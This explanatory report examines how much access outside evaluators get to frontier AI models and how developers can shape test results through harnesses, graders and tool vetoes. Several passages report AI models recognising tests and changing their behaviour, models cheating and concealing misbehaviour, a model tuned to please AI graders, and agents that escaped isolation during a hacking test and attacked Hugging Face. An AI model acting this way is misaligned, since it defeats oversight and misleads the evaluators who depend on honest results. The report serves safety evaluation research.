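Time limits how much an evaluator can do with other kinds of access. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. METR had about ten days to test it, and found that o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had already evaluated. But METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what either model could do, because small changes to the harness had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

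A test score shows that a model can do at least that well. To argue that a model is safe because it is incapable, an evaluator also needs evidence that more effort would not raise the score much. METR ran out of time before it could show that. A developer that allows only ten days can truthfully publish the low score, and readers may mistake it for the best the model can do.

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR again could not find an upper bound. This time it said it needed more hard tasks. An evaluator can write many of those before a model arrives, so more time with the model would not necessarily have solved the problem. METR relied instead on the general trend in AI capabilities and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

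### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the different kinds of access into three levels. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| | AL1 (black-box) | AL2 (grey-box) | AL3 (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off, versions from earlier in training | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, filter responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets, the filters themselves |
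| Information | Standing instructions to the model, outline of training topics, statements about internal results, details of safeguards | Detailed internal test methods, tool configurations and settings | Contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it suits | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, a release decision that depends on the result, or reliable privacy tools |

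The authors call a level "suitable" for these cases rather than required, although they read AL1 as the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers would accept. AL1 includes more access than "black-box" suggests. An evaluator who had the filters turned off but had no helpful-only model and only a week to work would fall well short of it. The authors think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

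The weak point is deciding which level applies. Evaluators are supposed to get AL2 for a model that makes a significant jump in capability, but the evaluation is partly meant to find out whether the model has made one. If the developer decides beforehand that a model is a minor update, the evaluator gets the level of access least likely to reveal a mistake. It would be safer to set the level by something known in advance, such as the safety claim the developer wants the evaluator to support.

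One kind of access also doesn't replace another. An evaluator who knows everything about the training data may still miss a backdoor, and one who has only a week can make little use of a thousand pages of internal documents.

### What companies have granted

The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison has the most systematic figures on access. In the table, a "base" model is one that has not yet had safety training.

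| Developer and model | Deepest access for any evaluator | Longest continuous access | Limits on queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box, filters off | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Higher than for customers, but capped |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks | Higher than for customers, but capped |
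| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not stated | None |

These figures come largely from the companies' own answers to a survey. They describe the best treatment any evaluator received, so the longest access and the deepest access may have gone to different evaluators. The longest period in the table comes from xAI, which didn't name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them about it. The comparison gives no figures for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had about a week or less with it.

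OpenAI's longest window was twenty business days, or four weeks, which is too short even for AL1. None of the four companies listed fine-tuning, log-probabilities or activations as the deepest access it had granted. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning and log-probabilities as the current state of the art because companies had provided both before.

The access periods reported for 2026 are no longer than earlier ones. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and ten with Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). But the amount of information supplied has grown. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks the company's AI research capabilities. METR relied mainly on this material and background on earlier models, and used its own tests as a complement. That was probably a sensible use of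 ten days, but it made the result less independent, because METR could not rerun 212 benchmarks in that time and had to take most of the scores on trust.

Limited access also limits which questions an evaluator can answer. METR examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so. METR said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims match what its developers intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that external testing "produced findings consistent with" the company's own determination about AI research. That may well be true, but a test of this depth can easily produce consistent findings, and a hurried reader could mistake them for confirmation.

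METR has been open about the difference that access makes. When METR (2026) published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it said they dated from September 23 and were based on API access and some company information. For its broader view of how far AI had automated research at Anthropic, it referred readers to its October assessment, which drew on much more internal information.

### Models that notice the test

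Apollo Research has wanted access to models' internals for years. Its *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) summarized a joint paper with academic researchers, which argued that knowing that a model does the right thing for the right reason is better than merely seeing it do the right thing. Apollo made a more urgent case in May 2026 with *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*, which starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and change its behavior accordingly. A deceptive model with that ability could behave well for the evaluator and badly once released.

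Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have speculated in their chains of thought that they might be in a test. An evaluator who can read the raw chain of thought can count these remarks, but the count doesn't show whether the suspicion changes what the model does. To find out, Apollo and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed reasoning about being tested, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognized could therefore understate its rate of covert actions by nearly half.

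A model may also recognize a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic checked Claude Mythos Preview for this using probes, small programs trained to detect a particular concept in a model's activations, and found unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases and written awareness in 0.8%. A newer method that translates activations into text detected signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a technique called steering to suppress the internal signals associated with being tested, and some forms of misbehavior increased.

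Apollo concludes that evaluators should get activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or test awareness, even if the model rarely mentions tests in its notes. It also asks that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the company's own staff used to test the model, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports part of this. Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior in fairly obvious ways, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't determine this in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because they would need deep access to internal systems.

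There is good evidence that test awareness distorts results, but weaker evidence that evaluators need activations to deal with it. The o3 experiment required an interface that accepts edited notes, which is more than ordinary black-box access, but a developer could offer it now without exposing the model's internals. The case for activations depends on unwritten awareness, and there are no known answers to check the probes or the translations against. The 6.5% figure also measures how often the model seemed to recognize a test, not how often it behaved better as a result. Apollo has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells deception detection. Even so, an evaluator who sees only the written notes can't check for unwritten awareness, and a claim that a model isn't deceptive needs that check.

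### What deeper access costs

Deeper access takes staff time, because the developer has to build a secure way to provide it and supervise its use. It can delay a release. It may also leave the evaluator with an outdated result, because a model can change a lot during the 20 business days before it ships. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems, along with the risk of leaks, by borrowing methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison. They admit that some of the privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use.

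The skills are scarce as well. A sparse autoencoder, one of the more promising tools on Tlaie and Farrell's list, breaks a model's activations down into features that a person can try to interpret. Someone has to train it on activations from the model being evaluated and then work out what the features mean. An organization excellent at writing virology questions may have nobody who can do this, in which case giving it activations would achieve very little.

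The results can also be inconclusive. Steering a model away from the idea that it is being tested may disturb other parts of its thinking, so it may behave differently under steering than it would after release. Internal documents can be just as hard to interpret. METR described its October 2026 assessment at Anthropic as "high-access", but found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about what that evidence meant.

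This is a reason to match access to the question, but it doesn't give developers a general excuse to refuse access. SecureBio needed a helpful-only model and perhaps another two weeks to resolve its difficulty with GPT-5.5, and access to activations would have been an expensive distraction. But no amount of black-box testing is enough to support a claim that a model isn't scheming. If a developer won't provide the access a claim requires, it should make a weaker claim.

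### Blocking a tool without naming it

A developer can stop an evaluator from using a tool without objecting to the tool. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering need activations, so an evaluator who receives only text can't use them. A method for estimating rare behavior from log-probabilities is useless if the API doesn't return them. Apollo's experiment on o3 would have been impossible through an interface that hides or locks the model's notes. A cap on queries can also rule out a large set of long tasks, if the evaluator runs out of quota before it has enough results to be confident.

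To outsiders, none of this looks like a veto, because the developer has offered its standard access, perhaps on the same terms it offers everyone else, and the evaluator has chosen tests that are possible with that access. The published report usually lists what the evaluator received. Unless it also lists what the evaluator requested, readers can't tell whether a missing test was unnecessary, too expensive or ruled out by limited access.

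Apollo's parity principle helps to distinguish these cases. Anthropic's staff have already used steering on two Claude models, so the company could hardly tell an outside evaluator that the technique is impossible or pointless. It could still argue that handing over activations would make the model easier to copy. One answer is what Tlaie and Farrell call de facto white-box access, in which the evaluator runs its tools on the model indirectly, without getting a copy of the weights. A developer that refuses even this needs a better reason than the risk that the weights will be stolen. But the evaluator must trust the developer to connect the tools to the right model and return the results unaltered.

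## Which tests and automated tools the evaluator may use

An evaluator with generous access to a model still has to choose what to run on it. A developer that dislikes the choice can refuse a tool outright or, less drastically, argue that the tool is faulty, supply a replacement, or help build the test in the first place. Sometimes the developer is right, and its involvement improves the evaluation.

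### Four kinds of tool

The simplest evaluation tool is a **test set**, a fixed collection of tasks with a method for marking the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software problems, and a model solves a problem if its repair passes the tests supplied with that problem. Even with a fixed test set, the tester's choices can change the score. OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used 489 for one model and all 500 for later ones. Anthropic also averaged results over 5 attempts for some models and 25 for another. The companies presented all these figures as SWE-bench Verified scores, and few readers check the details of how each was produced.

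A **harness** manages the model's memory, among other things. A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so the harness needs a rule for what to keep. It can delete the oldest text or have the model write a summary, a technique called compaction. The choice of rule can determine the result of the evaluation.

**Automated graders** mark answers that can't be checked against a simple answer key. A transcript reviewer is a grader that reads the whole record of a test, including the model's messages and the commands it ran. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built one to catch models cheating, because it had far too many transcripts for people to read. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes the system, which was built with the open-source framework Inspect. It sends each transcript to three AI models, along with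 the intended solution and a rubric that lists known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model reports any cheating it finds, cites the relevant messages and gives a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection when the average score was at least 5.

When reviewers' confidence scores are averaged, the choice of reviewers matters a lot. Suppose that two of three reviewers report cheating with confidence 8 and 7, and the third finds nothing, which counts as zero. The average is 5, so the case counts. If the developer had barred the model that gave the 8, the other two would average 3.5 and the case would not count.

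Evaluators are starting to share these tools. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on how to build and validate a reviewer. The UK institute has also worked with Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source framework for the same purpose.

**AI agents that probe a model** hold conversations with it. Anthropic released the best-known one, Petri, as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model then plays the user, invents the surrounding company and its software, and talks to the target model over many turns. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different approach. A separate "judge" model scores the transcripts for behavior such as deception. At launch, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 of these descriptions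 and found that some models would try to report a company for harmless acts such as putting sugar in candy.

Anthropic followed Petri with Bloom, which generates many scenarios to measure how often a model shows one behavior. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added a check on how realistic its scenarios are, because target models were recognizing them as tests.

Probing agents give a developer more to object to than a test set does. The evaluator can't list the questions in advance, because the auditor model generates them during the evaluation. Someone also has to choose the models that act as auditor and judge, and the best candidates usually come from the developer itself or one of its rivals.

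### How a harness changed the score on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions. The player has to work out the goal and rules by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The nonprofit ARC Prize designed the games so that people can solve them all. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

OpenAI was puzzled because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the result to two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.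 OpenAI switched on two settings in its API, one to retain the reasoning and one to replace deletion with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

This is about as good as a developer's objection gets, because OpenAI identified a mechanism, published the comparison and used settings that any customer can switch on. OpenAI also had an obvious motive, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2% five days earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts that score next to Sol's 38.3%, but the two aren't really comparable because Sol's figure comes from the public games, whereas ARC Prize's leaderboard uses a separate, unpublished set.

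François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built to beat the benchmark but considered general-purpose settings available to every API user fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could create a parity problem, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

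ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model both ways when it was released in September. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own memory-management features, which for OpenAI are the two settings from July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

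| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with no reasoning than on the standard harness at maximum effort. The standard harness results are also a bit strange, because Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. Something in that setup was interfering with the model. The adapter runs were cheaper too, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 on the standard harness.

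The gap remained in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, which its Astra version scored on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the standard setup.

ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things. The standard one compares models under identical conditions, and the adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the higher figure would be more relevant, because someone planning to misuse the model would switch on the same settings as any other customer. An evaluator who used only the standard harness would have badly underestimated Astra.

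Even the adapter may not show everything a model can do. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A harness tailored to the games would probably break Chollet's rule, which makes sense for a contest in general intelligence. But a criminal group that wanted help with one kind of attack would build that kind of specialized software, so a safety evaluator should be free to build it too.

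OpenAI had good reason to complain about ARC-AGI-3, because a low score made its model look less capable. In a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, a low score makes the model look safe, so a developer that noticed the same fault in that test's harness would have a commercial reason not to report it. Developers can therefore bias the results even if every objection they make is honest, by objecting only to the faults that hurt them.

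### Helping to build the test or choosing what it shows

A developer can influence a test's results without asking anyone to drop the test. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some developers could enter several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4.

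The same selection effect arises when a developer chooses among evaluators, but here all the scores come from one evaluator. If 27 versions were equally good and only chance separated their scores, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine, but the public can't tell how much. Critics also accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version that differed from the one it released, and The Next Web notes that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results.

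ARC Prize has a rule against this kind of use. In its testing policy, it tells developers that its evaluations are not a tool for developing models and that they should not expect repeated rounds of feedback. It also promises that no donation will affect what it tests or how, which matters because AI labs are among its donors.

In the case of FrontierMath, the developer paid for the test itself. The research institute Epoch AI published this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch was also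 preparing a holdout set whose solutions OpenAI would not see. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it the following April, though differences in the model version, the amount of computing used and the set of problems could explain the gap.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But it could have used the solutions to tune its setup, which its competitors could not do. The mathematicians who wrote the problems might also have wanted to know who was funding the work. The test now does little to distinguish the best models from one another. OpenAI reports a score of 98% on the test's hardest tier in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch post for the model.

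That post shows a more ordinary kind of influence. According to The Next Web, *Fortune* compared archived copies and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. OpenAI first listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on FrontierMath, then 78%, then 83%. Some of the edits helped Anthropic. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI partly defended the practice, saying that checkpoints, harnesses and grading are still changing in the last hours before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were less forgiving and called it "benchmaxxing" to rerun a test under new conditions until the number improves.

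OpenAI's figure for ARC-AGI-3 also went up. The draft it sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result for maximum effort, while the published post gives 99.9%, the result for high effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced one result with a higher one, which is harmless when the difference is this small but would matter much more if it were thirty points.

Developers should sometimes build tests themselves. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, points out that much of the necessary expertise and data is inside the companies. Building a test that depends on unusual ways of drawing out a model's abilities may require as much access as running it. The paper proposes asking first which bodies can build a given test and then which of those are suitable. It recommends a larger role for governments where the test requires classified information,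 or where the harm is severe and both companies and private evaluators have other incentives. On this view, OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was less of a problem than the secrecy about that funding and the unequal access to the answers.

### What an evaluation loses with one tool

Suppose an evaluator has three tools for detecting a hazard. If the hazard is present, the tools catch it with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their failures are independent. All three miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.19, so together they catch it 81% of the time. If the developer vetoes the best tool, the chance of catching it falls to 52%. The report may still look almost as thorough, since the evaluation uses two of the three tools.

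Now suppose the weakest tool also raises a false alarm on 30% of safe models, compared with 2% for each of the others.

| Tools used | Hazard caught | False alarm on a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 81% | 33% |
| Without the best | 52% | 31% |
| Without the weakest | 76% | 4% |

Removing the weakest tool lowers detection by five points and eliminates nearly all the false alarms. The case for removing it is even stronger than it appears from the table, because the tool flags safe models more often than hazardous ones. A developer that vetoed it would improve the evaluation, but a developer could also use the veto to remove the best tool, which would ruin the evaluation.

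The difficult disputes are about mediocre tools. If the weakest tool raised false alarms 10% of the time, dropping it would cut the overall false alarm rate from about 14% to 4%, but would again lower the detection rate by five percentage points. Whether to drop it depends on how common the hazard is and how bad it would be to miss it. If one model in ten has the hazard, the tool is worth keeping only for someone who thinks a missed hazard is at least 18 times as bad as a false alarm. Most of the harm from a false alarm falls on the developer, whose product is delayed, while much of the harm from a missed hazard falls on the public, so the two can agree on every fact about the tool and still disagree about using it.

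An objection to a tool deserves much more weight if the developer makes it before the test begins. A developer that can wait for the results and then veto any one tool will veto one that raised an alarm. The report then includes a hazard only if at least two tools catch it, which happens 34% of the time. That is worse than losing the best tool at the start.

Real tools rarely fail independently. Three graders built on similar models will tend to overlook the same things. In the extreme case, where the weaker tools catch only what the best one already catches, the three together detect 60% of hazards, and removing the best leaves 40%. The weakest tool then adds nothing. Evaluators should care how different their tools are, because a developer that blocks the only unusual one may do more damage than that tool's individual score suggests.

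Neither side will normally know these probabilities. Evaluators can estimate some of them by planting faults in a model, or examples of cheating in a set of transcripts, and counting how many each tool finds. A developer that thinks a tool is useless should be able to show it failing on cases like these. The developer may also have run the tools internally and know quite well which one finds the most problems. If the developer alone decides which tool to strike, it could strike that one.

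### Who should grade the transcripts

Automated graders create a problem that older industries don't have, because the best tools for grading one company's model are often its competitors' models. If an evaluator wants Claude to review transcripts from an unreleased OpenAI model, it normally has to send them to a service run by Anthropic or one of its cloud partners. The transcripts show what the new model can do. If they include the raw chain of thought, they also show how it reasons, and a rival could train its own model on that material.

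OpenAI can therefore reasonably object to this arrangement, at least before release. The evaluator can ask Anthropic not to store the transcripts, but OpenAI would still be relying on a competitor's promise. The objection gets weaker once the model is public, since anyone can then send its answers to any grader, though the raw chain of thought may remain secret.

The rival may also object. OpenAI and Anthropic have both barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. Grading a safety test isn't obviously model development, but developers are supposed to fix the problems that evaluators find, and a company that used a rival's grades to correct its model before launch would come closer to breaking that rule. An evaluator would be wise to get written permission from both the developer and the rival.

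**The developer's own model** avoids the leak because the transcripts never leave the company. It may also be the most capable model available for reading them, but it may favor models related to it. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, tested a version of this on older models. They trained one copy of a small model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had both larger models judge the copies' responses to 805 prompts. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 60.9% of the time.

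The two judges' ratings of the Claude-trained copy differed by almost 12 percentage points, too much to be chance with that many prompts. It is less clear which judge was biased. Claude may have favored its own style, or the Claude-trained copy may have been better and GPT-4o underrated it. The experiment also measured only preferences between answers. Looking for evidence that a model deleted a log file is a more factual task, so a bias toward familiar prose may affect it less.

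A more serious concern is that developers use AI graders to reward models during training, so a new model may have had a lot of practice at satisfying its own developer's grader. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. He bases this on his own and other people's use of the model and offers no measurement. If he is right, such a model is more likely to fool a grader from its own developer than any other grader.

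**Open-weight models** can run on the evaluator's own computers, so neither the developer nor a rival has to trust the other. The evaluator can also keep the same grader for years and rerun it on old transcripts, which is impossible if a company retires or alters the model behind its API. But open-weight models tend to be weaker. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, ARC Prize lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. Puzzle scores are only a rough guide to how well a model reads transcripts, but a grader that can't follow what a stronger model did is likely to miss the subtle cases.

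How much this matters depends on what the grader has to find. CAISI's reviewers receive the correct solution and a list of known tricks, which makes their work much easier than solving the task. A local model could probably do much of that work. Deciding whether a long negotiation contained a lie is harder because there is no reference answer.

**Human readers** leak nothing to a rival if they keep their agreements, and nobody has trained the model specifically to please them. But they are slow. Reading 3,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 working days for five people reading eight hours a day. METR has typically had ten working days with a new model.

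People are more useful for checking the automated reviewer's work. They can read every transcript it flags and a random sample of those it passes. If they read 300 of the passed transcripts and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the passed transcripts contain a problem the reviewer missed. Two readers could do this in about a week, which fits even a short access period.

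Before release, the most practical arrangement is probably for a local open-weight model to review the transcripts first and for people to check its work. The developer's own model can also review them if the evaluator reports its verdicts separately. It would be useful to know if it passes transcripts that the other reviewers flag. The evaluator can add rivals' models once the developer agrees or the model being evaluated is public.

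### How to object without a veto

ARC Prize's dispute with OpenAI ended well because ARC Prize heard OpenAI's objection but made the final decision itself. It kept its standard harness, added the one OpenAI wanted and promised to label both results, so readers who dislike one method can ignore its result. If OpenAI had been able to block the standard harness, nobody would have known that the score depended so heavily on how the model's memory was managed.

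The labeling is less reliable than promised. The results page gives one figure per model and does not mention harnesses. It lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, although the first comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapter. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage made this comparison without a warning. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6, which is still a very large improvement.

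Running everything twice is also expensive. At list prices, the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs in the table cost about $358,000, and each exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's policy. An evaluator with ten days of access might have to drop another test to run the developer's preferred one, and a developer could overwhelm an evaluator with requests for extra runs. It seems fair for a developer who wants a second version to pay for it and extend the access period.

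Publishing two results does not help when the developer has a reason to stay silent about a faulty harness. In that case, the evaluator needs to ask for the developer's best internal score on comparable tasks and the settings that produced it. If the developer got 80% and the evaluator got 30%, the evaluator's setup is probably the problem. A developer that answers truthfully gives up most of the advantage of staying silent.

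A developer should still be able to stop an evaluator from sending secret transcripts to a competitor or, after the escapes of 2026, from giving a probing agent unrestricted internet access. In both cases the danger comes from how the evaluator runs the tool, and the evaluator can usually answer the same question by running it another way. The developer can insist on a local grader or a sealed network, but if it rejects a competitor's grader, it should have to offer an alternative.

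## Confidentiality and security as grounds for refusal

When a developer refuses a request for access or objects to a tool, it usually says that agreeing could expose the model's weights, a trade secret, dangerous information or customer data, or that the test could harm third parties. These risks are real, but few justify refusing a test altogether, and an outsider can check some of the claims much more easily than others.

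### Stolen weights and stolen access

Developers guard model weights closely because a thief who copies them can run the model without filters and train away its refusals, and the developer can't undo the theft. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) found no case of an outside evaluator receiving an unprotected copy of frontier weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

A developer can reasonably refuse to hand over a copy of its model, and this rarely stops an evaluation because the evaluator's tools can run on the developer's computers. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte. If the developer limits a tool's output to 100 megabytes, that output could contain at most one ten-thousandth of the model. An outside security specialist could confirm that the limit works without learning anything about the model.

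Log-probabilities and activations need more care, since an attacker who collects enough of them can work out parts of a model's design. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, think a legal agreement could plausibly address this risk for log-probabilities, and that software might one day detect the systematic querying an attacker would need. A developer that cites theft to block a probe should have to explain how the probe's output could reveal the model's design.

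Criminals can also steal access to a model without copying it. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that a group had gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member was a contractor for the company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment.

Evaluators hold this kind of access too. METR (2026) reported in August that an attacker had obtained its API key in March. A METR researcher had kept the key on a personal cloud server, which a faulty app left open to the internet for several days. The key gave access only to public models, but the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because the developer had donated the credits, so METR had no bill to check and no spending limit.

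Attackers probed METR's public systems in May and also tried to phish its staff. They seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that held unpublished results and, by mistake, some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or took anything private.

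METR had described its protections in February, a month before the first incident. It uses six confidentiality levels and codenames such as "playful-panda", and it makes a separate, secret copy of its code for each evaluation. Only the researchers on that evaluation can query the model or read its answers. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines whether an organisation's security controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II report is needed to show that the controls work over several months.

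The separation between projects limited the damage in March, because the researcher who lost the key had no access to sensitive models. It failed in May, when sensitive outputs ended up in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto separate systems.

Each additional evaluator also gives attackers another way in. Suppose any outside organisation has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year. With nine of them, the number OpenAI listed for GPT-5, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If only two of the nine hold anything sensitive, the chance is about 4%. A developer can therefore reasonably limit who gets a helpful-only model and turn away an evaluator with poor security. But a company that already trusts contractors and vendors with its models can't reject an evaluator merely for being an outsider. It should hold evaluators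 to the same security standard as those contractors and vendors, and an auditor can check whether an evaluator meets it.

### Trade secrets, dangerous answers and customer data

Trade secrets include a model's architecture, its training methods and the way it generates answers. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor that learned a year's worth of these improvements could cut its computing needs by roughly 65%.

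A claim of confidentiality is the hardest to check, because an evaluator would have to see the information to judge whether it was secret. Developers also define confidential information very broadly. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published cover all outputs of unreleased models and the evaluator's own work product, much of which would be useless to a competitor. One excerpt ends confidentiality for most information after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret.

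Bucknall and colleagues also list some less respectable motives. A developer may hide its training data to avoid copyright claims, or stay vague about a model's version so that it can submit one version for testing and sell another. Giving each version an arbitrary identification number would easily solve the second problem, because evaluators could confirm which version they tested without learning how it works. Trade secrecy can justify withholding a training manual, but it is a weak reason to block a tool that only measures behavior.

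An evaluator testing for dangerous answers needs to see the material the developer is afraid of releasing. A helpful-only model may explain how to grow a virus, and details of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them. The developer can reasonably vet the people involved and insist that they keep transcripts on secured computers. It can also ask for time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI included such a delay in its principles for outside assessors. But refusing a test because the answers might be dangerous would defeat the test's purpose. If the developer doubts that an evaluator can handle the material, a government body with cleared specialists could judge whether it can. The evaluator's own questions may be as dangerous as the answers if weapons experts wrote the questions.

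Protecting customer data is a weak reason to refuse an ordinary model test, because the evaluator supplies its own questions. The tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data, and other developers could use the same arrangement. The reason is much stronger when someone wants to inspect training data or records of real use. A company may have trained its model on private material from its other services, and European data protection law may restrict sharing that material.

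An evaluator could query such a dataset without reading it, for example to check whether it contains a particular document. That would help with a copyright question, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt it would be enough for a broad search for harmful content. A data protection regulator could decide whether the law forbids closer inspection.

### Harm from the test itself

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking skill. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

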